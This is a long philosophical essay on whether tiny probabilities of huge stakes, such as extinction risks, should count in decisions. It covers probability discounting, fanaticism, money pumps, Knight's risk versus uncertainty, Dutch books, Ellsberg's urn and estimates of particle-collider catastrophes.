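Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed ignoring very small probabilities, an approach that its modern defender Bradley Monton named Nicolausian discounting. It needs a threshold below which probabilities are ignored. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a 56-year-old would die on a given day, which most people of that age disregard. Condorcet proposed one in 144,768. Monton considers the choice subjective within reason and, according to Barrett, suggests one in two quadrillion. At that level only the first fifty or so flips of the St Petersburg coin count, so the gamble is worth about fifty lives. Monton's threshold is 200 billion times lower than Buffon's, so two people who both ignore small probabilities could disagree about almost every real policy.

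The simplest version of the rule also fails when every outcome falls below the threshold. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a nuclear war will begin in the next century. Spread over about 36,500 days, that is an average chance of about 1.4 in a million per day. Someone who ignores every outcome less likely than one in 10,000 could ignore the possibility of war on each day, and so ignore the war entirely. The same person would have to consider the war if it were treated as a single outcome with a 5% chance. The answer depends on how finely the analyst divides the possibilities, which should make no difference.

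Beckstead and Thomas fix this problem with tail discounting. The analyst ranks an option's possible outcomes from worst to best, excludes the extremes at each end up to some small total probability, and calculates the expected value of the rest. The excluded outcomes are used only to break ties. How finely the outcomes are divided no longer matters, because whether a bad outcome is excluded depends on the total probability of anything that bad or worse.

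Even under this version, a chance of 10⁸⁰ lives just below the threshold is no better than a chance of one life just above it. The rule also still favors some long shots. If the threshold is 0.00001, then for any sure payoff there is a larger one that is worth more even at a probability of 0.000011. Barrett replies that the threshold is vague, like the line between a heap of sand and a few grains. Removing a single grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, but heaps exist. This fairly answers the objection that any exact number is arbitrary, but it gives little help to an agency deciding a borderline case.

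Pietro Cibinel raises a deeper problem for people who discount small probabilities. They need a procedure for separating the ones to ignore from the harmless ones, and Cibinel argues that the procedure will either produce fanatical verdicts itself or give them circular preferences. Barrett's examples show how each can happen.

Suppose a donor can either save 1,000 lives for certain or fund research with a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of producing 10²⁷ happy lives. The research has an expected value of a billion lives, but tail discounting favours saving the 1,000, as most people would. Now suppose there is already a 1% chance that the 10²⁷ lives will come about whatever the donor does, and the research raises that chance to slightly above 1%. An outcome with a 1% chance is not in the tail, so the increase counts in full and the donor should fund the research. Work against extinction resembles this second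 case, because humanity has a substantial chance of surviving without any particular grant.

Barrett leans towards discounting small probabilities of making a difference, regardless of what would have happened otherwise. On this view, the donor chooses the charity in both cases, but preferences can be circular. Suppose a woman ignores any chance of 5% or less and starts with a guaranteed $1,000,000.

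1. She swaps it for a 95% chance of $1,000,000 plus a certain $50, since she ignores the 5% loss.
2. She swaps that for a 90% chance of $1,000,000 plus a certain $100, for the same reason.
3. She is offered the certain $1,000,000 again. It raises her chance by 10%, which she does not ignore, so she gives up the $100 and takes it.

If each swap carries a small fee, she ends where she began, minus three fees.

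Petra Kosonen has built a money pump that works against tail discounting too. In Barrett's version, there is a 10% chance that two boxes are both "winners"; otherwise both are "losers". If they are winners, the risky box has an even chance of holding $1,000,000 or nothing, and the safe box holds $1,000. If they are losers, the risky box holds $20 and the safe box $10. With a 5% threshold, someone who discounts tails ignores the overall 5% chance of a million, so she values the risky box at $20 and the safe box at $109. She pays for the safe box, then learns whether the boxes are winners and pays to switch either way. If they are winners, the chance of a million is now 50%, which is too high to ignore. If they are losers, the risky box holds $10 more than the safe one. She still loses money if she plans ahead, because she then pays to take the safe box before hearing the news, when she could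 have had it for nothing by waiting.

### Putting a ceiling on utility

Economists more often avoid fanaticism by giving utility an upper limit. Suppose the utility of n happy years is n/(n + 1,000), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. The dying person accepts the devil's first six trades, up to a million years with a probability of 99.4%. The person refuses the seventh because it would raise utility by only 0.09%, from about 0.9990 to 0.9999, too little to make up for a 0.1% drop in probability.

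A ceiling on utility gives a sensible answer for one person's lifespan, but it is much less plausible as a moral theory. Beckstead and Thomas see no reason why the millionth life of suffering should be less bad than the first. A ceiling also makes decisions depend on how much good already exists elsewhere. If the world's population has already brought utility close to the limit, additional lives hardly matter, however many there are.

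Barrett uses this to reach a conclusion worse than fanaticism. Suppose a person is almost certain that the world contains 10¹⁰ happy lives, but thinks there is a 10⁻¹⁸ chance that they are its only inhabitant. They can choose an option that adds 10⁶⁰ lives if the other people exist, or one that adds a single life if they are alone. If the value of 10¹⁰ lives is close enough to the ceiling, the second option is better, although it almost certainly achieves nothing and would achieve very little if it worked.

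A ceiling on utility may not even limit spending to prevent extinction. Suppose extinction is unlikely, and survival would bring a future close to the best possible. Saving one life for certain would then probably improve a world already near the ceiling, and so add almost no utility. Preventing extinction would raise utility from a much lower level to a very high one. Tarsney shows that someone with bounded utility may therefore prefer a tiny reduction in extinction risk to saving a life for certain.

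### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

These difficulties lead some philosophers to accept fanaticism. *In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) begins with a choice between saving one life for certain and funding speculative research with a tiny chance of bringing infinitely many blissful lives into existence. Most people would save the life. Wilkinson argues that a theory that always supports the certain option in such cases has worse implications elsewhere.

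One of his arguments assumes that multiplying every payoff by the same number doesn't change which gamble is better. On that assumption, a person who rejects fanaticism has to say that there is some tiny probability at which no prize, however large, is better than even the smallest sure benefit. According to the Global Priorities Institute's summary of the paper, if the probability is lowered from one to that level in small steps, then at some step no prize at the lower probability is better than even the most trivial prize at the higher one. Rejecting fanaticism therefore makes a person's judgments extremely sensitive to a small change in probability, which was supposed to be the problem with fanaticism.

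Another argument for fanaticism relies on stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some level. Under almost every decision theory, people should choose the dominant option. In one example, one of five balls is drawn at random. A long shot saves 1,000 lives if ball 1 is drawn and nobody otherwise, while a safe option saves one life whichever ball is drawn. The same draw also determines how many other people survive in a place that nobody here can affect.

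| Lives saved | Ball 1 | Ball 2 | Ball 3 | Ball 4 | Ball 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsewhere | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Long shot plus elsewhere | 1,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Safe option plus elsewhere | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Under either option, there is a one-in-five chance of each of the totals 1, 2, 3 and 4 lives. In the remaining fifth of cases, the total is 1,000 lives with the long shot and 5 with the safe option, so the long shot dominates. If lives that no one can affect should make no difference to the choice, the long shot must also be better without those lives. The same argument applies with a billion balls and a one-in-a-billion chance, provided the prize is large enough.

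Jeffrey Sanford Russell found that this argument's two principles contradict each other when value has no limit. Barrett explains the case with a pointer that is equally likely to land left or right. A gamble called Leftie pays 2 lives if the pointer lands left. If it lands right, Leftie pays 4, 8, 16 and so on, each prize half as likely as the one before, as in the St Petersburg game. Rightie is the same with left and right reversed, so the two gambles offer the same chance of every prize. If Leftie is then added to each, Leftie plus Leftie pays 4 lives with a chance of one half, 8 with a chance of one quarter and 16 with a chance of one eighth, while Rightie plus Leftie pays 6, 10 and 18 with the same chances. The fanatic's argument assumed that adding the same thing to two equally good gambles could not make one better than the other, but here it does.

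Fanatics are also vulnerable to a money pump. They value an unflipped St Petersburg coin above any finite prize, and they would pay a little to exchange it for a second coin with slightly higher prizes. Once the second coin has landed, its prize is finite, and they would pay any finite sum to get the first coin back. Beckstead and Thomas add that reckless people become obsessed with infinity, since any chance of an infinite payoff outranks every finite good. Their main reason to prevent climate change might then be that our descendants could discover a way to create infinite value.

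Barrett calls the rejection of fanaticism "moderation", and concludes that it remains the more reasonable view because its opponents can't claim consistency for their own view. This defence largely succeeds, since Wilkinson's arguments show that moderation has drawbacks, but not that those of fanaticism are less serious. Barrett doesn't claim to have settled which kind of moderation is right, and the answer matters a great deal for how to weigh extinction risks.

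### Small changes in large probabilities

In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney argues that this debate has relied on unrepresentative examples. Policies against extinction usually make a small change to a probability that is already substantial, as one vote does in a close election, rather than offering a slim chance of escaping otherwise certain extinction. Anyone who wants to resist fanaticism in these cases needs a stronger rule, that a big enough guaranteed improvement is always better than a small enough change in probability, whatever the starting probability.

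The stronger rule can count every reform in a series as an improvement even though the series ends where it began. A draw might have a million equally likely results, each leading to a future with billions of people. One reform would save one more life whatever the result, but a million people would die if result 1 came up. If the rule favours saving one life for certain over any one-in-a-million shift, this reform counts as an improvement. So does a second reform that puts the loss on result 2, and so on through the list. After a million reforms, every result has gained a million lives and lost a million, which leaves the same number of lives as before the first reform.

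In the 2026 book *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney concludes that rational people may differ widely over extreme risks. They may have bounded utility, or no settled preference between a long shot and a safe bet. Tarsney considers only complete fanaticism and complete anti-fanaticism irrational, the first because of St Petersburg games and the second because of circles like the one above.

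On its own, this would be of little use to a government, since two agencies could make opposite decisions and both be rational. But Tarsney thinks stochastic dominance narrows the choice in practice. In the five-ball draw, the long shot became the better option once the total included uncertain lives elsewhere. Real totals are also very uncertain, since estimates of how many people have ever lived are off by billions, and estimates for animals are far rougher. When this background is uncertain enough, and extreme values are common enough, the option with the higher expected value often dominates, so even people who reject expected value have to choose it.

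This happens roughly when the long shot's probability exceeds the sure benefit divided by the spread of the background, which Tarsney measures as the gap between its 25th and 75th percentiles. If the spread is ten billion lives, any chance above one in ten billion of a vast enough payoff beats saving one life for certain. A good health charity saves a life for about $3,500. On Tarsney's figures, the chance that the same sum prevents extinction and secures a very good future is between about 1.4 in 10¹⁵ and 3.5 in 10¹². The range straddles his threshold, and he thinks careful analysis would probably favour preventing extinction.

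That conclusion depends heavily on including animals in the background. If the background included only human lives, with a spread of ten billion, even the higher estimate would fall short by a factor of about thirty. It is odd that the case for a grant today should depend on how well prehistoric fish lived. Barrett's preferred form of discounting avoids this because it counts only the difference an action makes, but it sometimes violates stochastic dominance. Tarsney would keep dominance and accept the oddity. The argument does avoid some of the strangest requirements of expected value. For example, anyone might be carrying a new pathogen that could end humanity, but the chance is too small for dominance to require wearing protective equipment to work every day.

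The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel treats formal decision theory as an optional tool. On his view, people can use it where it helps and set it aside where it leads to absurd results, without first finding the faulty axiom. This works well enough for ordinary people, but it is harder for officials, who must explain why they used the theory for flood walls and not for pandemics. They can't easily justify the difference by saying that the answer looked absurd, because anyone can say that about any result they dislike.

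### Whether the stake is astronomical

A less philosophical reply to fanaticism is that the stake may be much smaller than Bostrom's calculation of future lives suggests. Thorstad assumes that every century carries the same risk r and adds up the chances of surviving one more century, two more and so on. The sum is the expected number of further centuries, (1 − r)/r. With Ord's estimate of one in six, that is (5/6) ÷ (1/6) = 5 centuries.

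Suppose a government could remove this century's risk entirely. Humanity would be sure to survive this century and could expect five more after it, for a total of six. This is a gain of one expected century, and no programme that reduces only this century's risk could gain more. The gain is one century whatever r is, because the expected total rises from (1 − r)/r to 1/r.

Bostrom's modest calculation valued a 10⁻⁸ cut in risk at 100 million lives. If we keep his population of a billion, with lives of a hundred years, but assume that the risk stays at one in six per century, surviving this century is worth six expected centuries, or six billion lives. A 10⁻⁸ cut in this century's risk then saves 60 lives in expectation, a benefit we can value without a theory of tiny probabilities.

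Defenders of the large figure reply with the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that risk will soon fall to near zero. In his 2026 book, Tarsney considers it overconfident to give this hypothesis less than a 0.1% chance. Adding a 0.1% chance of surviving for Bostrom's full ten million centuries to Thorstad's model increases the expected future from about five centuries to about 10,000, which makes the same cut in risk worth about 100,000 lives.

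Whether this reply is fanatical depends on the probability it uses. A probability of 0.1% is ten times Buffon's threshold, so someone who ignores only very small probabilities has to take it seriously. Tarsney also considers a one-in-a-billion-billion chance of the 10⁵² lives in Bostrom's larger scenario, which still gives an expected 10³⁴ lives. That calculation depends on ignoring no probability, however small, so a reader who distrusts Pascal's mugger has the same reason to distrust it. The moderate version of the reply depends on evidence that risk will fall and stay low, and assigning a small probability because that evidence is missing is a weak substitute.

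### Extinction, seat belts and the unit of choice

Kosonen built the money pump against discounting, but also argues that discounting would leave most of the case for preventing extinction intact. The overall risk is not tiny. Tarsney cites a 2023 forecasting project in which the median specialist put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median "superforecaster", chosen for a good record on short-term questions, put it at 1%. Tail discounting would still count extinction, because it ignores only the very best and very worst outcomes. Kosonen places extinction somewhere between these extremes, because there is a real chance that the future will contain more suffering than happiness, which would be worse than extinction, and a real chance that it will be much better than extinction.

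She also finds that the argument works without a huge future. She assumes that a billion dollars spent on AI safety would lower the risk of extinction by at least one in 100,000, and compares donating $10,000 to AI safety with donating it to malaria prevention, where it would save about 2.5 lives. With a steady population of 11 billion, AI safety comes out ahead if humanity lasts another 265 years. Thorstad's formula gives humanity about 500 more years even at a risk of one in six per century. So AI safety still comes out ahead under the pessimistic model that shrinks Bostrom's total to almost nothing, as long as the assumed effect of the spending is right.

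Discounting small probabilities is a stronger objection when applied to the difference that one action makes. A one-in-100,000 reduction in risk is below Buffon's threshold, slightly above Condorcet's and far above Monton's. The $10,000 donation reduces the risk by one in ten billion, which is above only Monton's threshold.

Seat belts are the standard counterexample to the view that very small probabilities may be ignored. Suppose wearing one lowers the chance of dying on a single trip by one in ten million. Few people think it foolish to buckle up, so they don't seem to ignore tiny probabilities. Defenders of discounting reply that people choose a habit and judge it as a whole. Over two trips a day for fifty years, or 36,500 trips, the belt lowers the chance of death by about one in 270, which is well above Buffon's threshold.

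But if tiny benefits may be added together for seat belts, it is hard to forbid adding them together for efforts to prevent extinction. Kosonen imagines an asteroid heading for Earth and a large stock of cheap interceptors, each very unlikely to work. If each independently has a one-in-a-million chance of success, launching five million gives a 99.3% chance that at least one succeeds. Someone who judged each launch separately, ignoring very small probabilities, would fire none. One objection is that a single donor controls only one interceptor. The donor cannot choose what happens with the others, so a donor who cares only about consequences seems to have no reason to count what those others would achieve together.

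This objection is much weaker against a government, which often controls all the small measures being added together. Shulman and Thornley's package was meant to lower the risk of global catastrophe by one in a thousand, and Congress could vote on it as a single measure. If the package were divided into 10,000 equal grants, each would lower the risk by one in ten million, and an official who applied Condorcet's threshold to each grant would reject them all. But adding small chances together does not always make them large enough to matter. A million payments to muggers, each with one chance in 10¹⁶ of being honest, still leave only one chance in ten billion that any of them returns with the reward.

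## The difference between risk and uncertainty

A threshold for ignoring small probabilities is useful only if officials can tell which side of it a probability lies on. For floods and car crashes they can look at the records. Nobody has records of human extinction, or of a war between countries with thousands of nuclear weapons, which is why critics object that such events have no usable probability. Their argument is short:

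1. Expected value can guide a policy only if the probabilities in the calculation are justified.
2. Nobody has justified probabilities for unprecedented catastrophes.
3. Therefore expected value cannot guide policy on unprecedented catastrophes.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who wants to keep using expected value has to reject one of them. Most of the dispute is about the word "justified". People can nearly always give a number if pressed, but it isn't obvious why they are entitled to rely on it.

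### Knight and Keynes

The American economist Frank Knight drew the distinction between risk and uncertainty to explain profit. In theory, competition pushes prices down to costs and leaves no profit, yet real businesses make profits and losses. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) attributed these profits and losses to dangers that nobody can measure. If one warehouse in a thousand burns down each year, an insurer can cover thousands of warehouses and treat the fires as a regular cost. Knight called this "risk", because the insurer knows how the outcomes are distributed across a group of similar cases. He used "uncertainty" for situations so unusual that no such group exists.

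*Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* sorts probabilities by how people arrive at them. A gambler can calculate the chances of a fair die in advance, while an insurer has to work out the chance of a fire from records of past fires. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory has only an estimate, because there are too few similar decisions to show how often such estimates are wrong.

Knight qualified his distinction, however. He thought the difference between statistics and estimates was one of degree, because there is probably always some basis for comparison. He also insisted that the manufacturer forms a judgment of probability and a further judgment of how far to trust it. Knight held that when someone faces a single case, it makes no practical difference whether the uncertainty is measurable. Such a person cannot pool cases as an insurer pools warehouses. Extinction is an extreme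 example of an isolated case. Knight's distinction therefore explains why insurers could not cover it, but gives a government little reason to disregard its best estimate of the probability.

John Maynard Keynes, the other usual authority, described a scale of uncertainty in *The General Theory of Employment* (1937), an article defending his book of almost the same name. Roulette is not uncertain in his sense, life expectancy is slightly uncertain, and the weather is moderately uncertain. At the far end he put the price of copper and the rate of interest twenty years ahead, and the prospect of a European war, which began two and a half years later. He wrote that "we simply do not know" about these matters and saw no scientific basis for calculating any probability of them.

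Keynes wrote that people have to act despite their ignorance, so they do their best to forget it and behave as if they had multiplied each advantage and disadvantage by its probability and added up the results. He thus agreed that decisions can look like expected-value calculations, but denied that the people making them had the knowledge such a calculation needs.

In *Radical uncertainty and pragmatism*, the political scientist Janice Gross Stein (2024) separates ordinary uncertainty, where people at least know the possible consequences, from radical uncertainty, where they don't know all of them. Whether China will attack Taiwan in the next decade is her example of ordinary uncertainty. Stein reads Keynes as raising the problem of radical uncertainty, but most of his examples fit ordinary uncertainty better. The prospect of a European war does, for instance, because everyone in 1937 knew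 what such a war was. A danger from a technology that nobody has yet invented is a clearer case of radical uncertainty, because nobody can list the outcomes that would need probabilities.

The economists John Kay and Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, apply the objection to catastrophes in general. Phillips-Robins quotes them as saying that anyone who describes catastrophic pandemics, environmental disasters, nuclear annihilation or "our subjection to robots" in terms of probabilities misleads themselves and others. They think we can "talk only in terms of stories" about such things. A story can describe how a disaster might happen without an estimate of how likely it is.

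This claim is too broad. Pandemics have a long record, and Phillips-Robins notes that their death tolls follow a power law, a fat-tailed pattern in which the few largest outbreaks account for most of the deaths. That record is evidence about pandemics, though it is weak evidence about engineered pathogens. Climate damage is an intermediate case. Researchers have to predict emissions, then the warming they cause, then the effects of that warming on health and growth, and some experts call the final figures little better than guesses. Subjection to robots has no record at all. Relying on stories doesn't avoid the problem, because anyone who calls one story plausible and another far-fetched has already roughly compared their probabilities. A ministry with a fixed budget would have to make many such comparisons.

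### Probabilities as betting odds

Frank Ramsey, a young philosopher and mathematician whom Keynes had supported at Cambridge, offered a different account of probability. In the 1920s he proposed measuring a person's degree of belief by the bets they would accept. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if a major war breaks out this decade. If a woman considers $30 a fair price for buying or selling the ticket, her subjective probability of war is 30%.

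The statistician Leonard Savage developed this idea into a full theory in 1954. The consistency argument for expected value can take the probabilities as given, but Savage's version also derives them from preferences. Anyone whose preferences satisfy his seven postulates chooses as if they had exactly one probability for every event. Someone who accepts this theory will reject the premise that unprecedented catastrophes lack justified probabilities. On this view, a person's probabilities only have to be consistent with one another. They should change with evidence, but they can be legitimate without being based on a frequency. Ramsey was more careful than some of his successors. According to Stein, he compared his method to the frictionless planes of physics and warned that it did not suit real decision-makers.

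The best-known argument that a person's probabilities must be consistent uses a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose the woman puts the chance of war at 30% and the chance of no war at 60%. She would then consider $30 a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if there is a war, and $60 a fair price for one that pays $100 if there isn't. A bookmaker buys both tickets from her for $90. Exactly one ticket will win, so she pays out $100 and loses $10 either way. If she had said 40% and 70%, the bookmaker would have sold her both tickets for $110, and she would have collected only $100. She can avoid a guaranteed loss only if her two probabilities add up to 100%.

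The bookmaker can guarantee a profit from her only if her probabilities are inconsistent, however little she knows. A 1% chance of war and a 99% chance of peace are consistent, and so are 60% and 40%. The argument would not help a government choose between those estimates, although they might lead to very different defence budgets.

It also assumes that she will always take one side of a bet. Suppose instead that she will pay up to $20 for the war ticket but won't sell it for less than $40. She will pay up to $60 for the peace ticket but won't sell it for less than $80. A bookmaker who bought both tickets from her would pay at least $120 to collect $100, and one who sold her both would receive at most $80 and owe $100. Nobody can make a Dutch book against her, even though she has no single probability of war. Phillips-Robins, who defends the use of probabilities, accepts that many commentators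 find the assumption far-fetched, and that people offered bets on outlandish events tend to decline them.

The economist Milton Friedman drew on everyday behaviour rather than bets. He argued that even if people refuse to quantify a risk, economists may treat them as if they had given every conceivable event a numerical probability. Phillips-Robins illustrates this with New Yorkers who say nobody can put a probability on a terrorist attack on the subway tomorrow. They still go to work, which they surely wouldn't do if they thought an attack likely.

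Going to work reveals only an upper limit on the probability that a commuter assigns to dying in an attack. Suppose she values a day at the office at $300 and her life at $10 million. By taking the train, she shows that she thinks her chance of dying in an attack is below about one in 33,000. She would make the same trip if she thought it was one in a million or one in a billion, so her behaviour is consistent with many different beliefs.

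### Decisions that nobody can refuse

Phillips-Robins thinks the case for using probabilities doesn't depend on a bookmaker offering bets. A person can decline a bet, but someone at a crosswalk has to either cross or not. A policymaker also has to choose, even if the choice is to do nothing, and each choice is an implicit bet on whether a policy's costs exceed its benefits. He concludes that "deep uncertainty", his term for situations where nobody can give numerical probabilities, is an incoherent idea in practical policymaking.

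Suppose a safety rule costs $1 billion and would certainly prevent a disaster that would do $500 billion of damage. The rule breaks even if the chance of the disaster is one in 500, or 0.2%. A regulator who rejects the rule acts as if the chance is lower than that, and one who adopts it acts as if the chance is higher. Regulators have to choose even if the probability is unknowable, so doing nothing isn't neutral.

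But the regulator's decision doesn't show what the regulator believes. The agency may have lacked the legal power to issue the rule, or the minister may have disliked it. Even a regulator who cared only about costs and benefits would have shown only whether they thought the probability was above or below 0.2%. Phillips-Robins also says that if policymakers choose wrongly, reality will make a book against them. That stretches the comparison, because a Dutch book guarantees a loss whatever happens, while a policymaker who guesses wrong has lost a bet, as people with consistent beliefs often do.

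An English lawsuit that Keynes discussed in A Treatise on Probability (1921) shows how far the odds implied by an action can be from a justified belief. A woman had reached the last 50 of a beauty competition with 12 prizes when the organiser wrongly kept her from competing further. The defence argued that nobody could calculate the value of her chance, since it depended on one man's taste. The court replied that the organiser still had to pay damages even if they could not be calculated precisely, and the jury awarded her £100. If her chance was the average, 12 in 50, the award implied that a prize was worth about £417. Keynes thought that even £400 was more than anyone could fairly have estimated, and doubted that the jury had reasoned this way. The jury had to name a sum and was right to do so, but no one can infer from the £100 that it held any particular belief about her chances.

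Phillips-Robins quotes the philosopher Jon Elster as saying that one could certainly get a political scientist to state a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, and then asking whether anyone would contemplate acting on it. The legal scholars Jacob Gersen and Adrian Vermeule similarly object that numbers extracted "by brute force" lack "any credible epistemic warrant". They add that, without good probabilities, planning for the worst outcome and planning for the best are equally rational.

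Phillips-Robins replies that since people can't avoid making estimates, they should make better ones. Officials can study a question systematically, correct for known biases and revise their estimates as they learn more. People who rely on intuition or on a rule of precaution are just as prone to bias. This reply deals fairly well with careless forecasting. But even if Elster's political scientist is careful, hardly anything known today bears on Norwegian politics a thousand years from now, and the forecaster will never find out whether the estimate was any good.

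Elster's example is also persuasive partly because nobody has to decide anything about Norway in the year 3000. If Norwegian engineers were designing a store for radioactive waste, they would have to decide whether to rely on a government to guard it for that long. They might sensibly avoid having to make a forecast by choosing a design that is safe without guards. Most policies against catastrophe, however, depend on at least a rough estimate of how likely the catastrophe is.

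Phillips-Robins uses the forced-choice argument against the premise that unprecedented catastrophes have no usable probabilities. The argument works better against the demand that people justify probabilities before using them. If every option involves a bet, a poorly supported estimate may still be the best guide available, and replacing it with an unstated hunch would be no improvement. Elster, Gersen and Vermeule would have to say what else should guide the decision, and why that guide needs less justification than the estimate.

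### Ellsberg's urn

Many economists doubted that Knight's distinction mattered for behaviour. Kenneth Arrow thought that Knight's uncertainties had surprisingly many of the properties of ordinary probabilities, and that people reacted to both in about the same way (quoted in the notes to Ellsberg 1961, *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*). Knight had said something similar himself. He thought that a man who had to bet on a draw from an urn of red and black balls, without knowing how many of each it held, would have to treat the colours as equally likely.

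Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the RAND Corporation who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, found a case in which people do nothing of the kind. An urn contains 90 balls. Thirty are red and the other 60 are black or yellow, in a proportion that nobody reveals. Someone draws one ball, and each bet pays as follows:

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60 balls) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
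| A | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| B | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| C | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| D | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Most people prefer A to B because A wins on exactly 30 balls, while B might win on anywhere from none to 60. Most people also prefer D to C, because D wins on exactly 60 balls and C might win on as few as 30. Each choice looks reasonable, but no single set of probabilities can justify both.

1. Preferring A to B implies that red is more likely than black: P(red) > P(black).
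2. Preferring D to C implies that P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow).
3. Taking P(yellow) from both sides leaves P(black) > P(red), which contradicts the first step.

The two choices violate a postulate that is part of what Savage called the sure-thing principle. If two bets pay the same when a certain event happens, the amount they pay in that case should not affect the choice between them. A and B both pay nothing on yellow, and C and D both pay $100 on yellow. Otherwise C is the same as A and D is the same as B, so someone who prefers A to B should prefer C to D. Neither a dislike of gambling nor the falling value of extra money can explain the choices, since every bet pays either $100 or nothing.

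Ellsberg put bets like these to some of the leading theorists of his day and let them think about their answers. Paul Samuelson kept to the postulates. Others, including Savage himself when Ellsberg last tested him, broke them and stood by their choices even after seeing that they had done so. Ellsberg describes the behaviour as deliberate and orderly. People facing such bets act as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates suggest, though they do not expect the worst.

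A defender of Savage can reply that the bettor could toss a coin before the draw and bet on black if it lands heads and on yellow if it lands tails. The chance of winning is then half the chance of black plus half the chance of yellow, which is half of 60/90, or one in three, whatever the mix in the urn. This equals the chance of red, so anyone who would pay extra to bet on red could get the same chance for free by tossing a coin.

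The coin-toss reply is persuasive about urns because a bet on yellow can pay as much as a bet on black. Governments can't arrange matching bets on catastrophes. A treaty that helps if a nuclear war was coming has no counterpart that helps equally if it wasn't, so officials have no such pair of options to choose between by tossing a coin. The urn example makes it hard to insist that every reasonable person has a single probability for everything, though it doesn't prove that officials should dislike unknown odds. Nor does it support doing less about a danger because its probability is unknown, since the cautious people Ellsberg describes give bad outcomes extra weight.

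### Ranges of probability

Many philosophers and economists take a position between Savage's and that of Kay and King. They think that evidence often supports a range or set of probabilities rather than a single one. In Ellsberg's urn, the chance of red is one in three and the chance of black is anywhere from zero to two in three. The woman who would buy a war ticket at $20 and sell it at $40 has beliefs of this kind.

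Keynes had worked out much of this by 1921, and Zappia, in *Keynes's Treatise on Probability at 100 Years*, stresses his idea that probabilities are often not numbers. Keynes compared probability with similarity. An expert may be able to say that certain marks make it more probable that a particular artist painted a picture, but not that they make it two or three times as probable. Sometimes people can't even rank two probabilities. If the barometer is high but the clouds are black, Keynes thought there might be no answer to whether rain is more likely than not. He also noticed that people often place an unmeasured probability between two measured ones, in effect giving it a range.

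Two equal probabilities can also rest on evidence of different quality. Suppose one man has counted 50 red and 50 black balls in an urn, and another knows only that it contains both colours. Both may say that the chance of drawing red is 50%. If someone then draws ten balls, replacing each one, and all ten are red, the first man has no reason to change his estimate, but the second should raise his a good deal. The single figure of 50% doesn't show this difference, which Knight had in mind when he separated measurable from unmeasurable uncertainty.

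A 2011 meeting shows why the distinction matters in government. In Kay and King's account, which Stein retells, President Obama asked his advisers how likely it was that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Pakistan. The leader of the CIA team said 95%, most of the others said about 80%, and a few went as low as 30% or 40%. Obama called it a coin flip and later complained that the probabilities had disguised the uncertainty. Stein adds that the advisers had not separated their estimates from their confidence in them. She thinks quantifying beliefs this way makes leaders overconfident, because they come to think they are dealing with a manageable risk.

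That is a real danger, but it comes largely from reducing the answers to one number. The range of estimates, from 30% to 95%, was useful because it showed Obama how widely people with much the same evidence disagreed. An average would have concealed that disagreement, as would refusing to give figures. Bin Laden was there, but one event can't show which adviser had judged the evidence best.

Those who favour ranges can accept that probabilities need justification before they guide policy. They reject the other premise as too sweeping, because evidence that cannot justify a single number may still justify a range, which is enough for some decisions. The safety rule that costs $1 billion and prevents $500 billion of damage breaks even at a probability of 0.2%. If the evidence supports a range of 0.5% to 5%, the expected benefit is between $2.5 billion and $25 billion, and the regulator should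 adopt the rule without choosing a single probability. If the range is 0.01% to 5%, the expected benefit could be as low as $50 million, and the regulator cannot tell from the calculation whether to adopt the rule.

Critics can fairly object that someone who can't justify saying 1% may be no better able to justify saying "between 0.01% and 5%". Limits do need less evidence than exact figures, as the commuter's trip to work suggests, and a forecaster can widen a range until the evidence supports it. But for a danger with no close historical precedent, that range could be so wide that it includes the break-even point of almost every policy. In those cases Kay and King would be right in practice, because the regulator could not get an answer from the formula and would need either better evidence or some other rule for choosing.

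## Whether estimates for unprecedented catastrophes can be trusted

Specialists have published probabilities for a particle collider destroying the Earth and for AI causing human extinction. The collider estimates are tiny and come from long physical arguments, while the AI estimates range from almost zero to 20% or more and come mostly from judgment.

At least one famous estimate seems to have had no calculation behind it. In a 1959 interview, the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said that he would have called off the first atomic bomb tests if the chance of a global catastrophe from a bomb igniting the atmosphere had exceeded three in a million, and that calculation put it slightly lower. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, could not see how any meaningful calculation would produce such a number. The Los Alamos report gives strong physical reasons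 against a runaway reaction, but no probability. Hans Bethe, a leading physicist on the bomb project, suggested through an intermediary that Compton had made the figure up.

### Colliders, cosmic rays and the Moon

In 1999 the press began asking whether the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), about to open at Brookhaven National Laboratory, could destroy the planet. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes three feared disasters. If empty space is not in its lowest energy state, a violent collision might tip it into a lower one. The change would spread at the speed of light and apparently leave nothing alive. A collision might also create a strangelet, a speck of hypothetical "strange matter" that could turn ordinary nuclei into more of itself until it had consumed the Earth. Finally, a collision might create a black hole, which was the main worry about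 the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN.

Physicists reply that cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have struck the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it, many of them with far more energy than a collider can reach. But a strangelet made by a cosmic ray would be moving fast, so it would be less likely to react with the matter around it than one made in a collider, where two beams meeting head-on could leave it almost at rest. Groups led by the physicists Wit Busza and Arnon Dar therefore had to make assumptions about how strangelets form and move. Busza's group reasoned from the survival of the Moon, and Dar's from the rate at which astronomers see stars explode.

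| Bound | Highest chance of catastrophe in ten years of RHIC | Multiplied by six billion people |
|---|---|---|
| Busza, least cautious assumptions | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.12 deaths |
| Dar, main result | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 120 deaths |
| Busza, intermediate assumptions | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 deaths |
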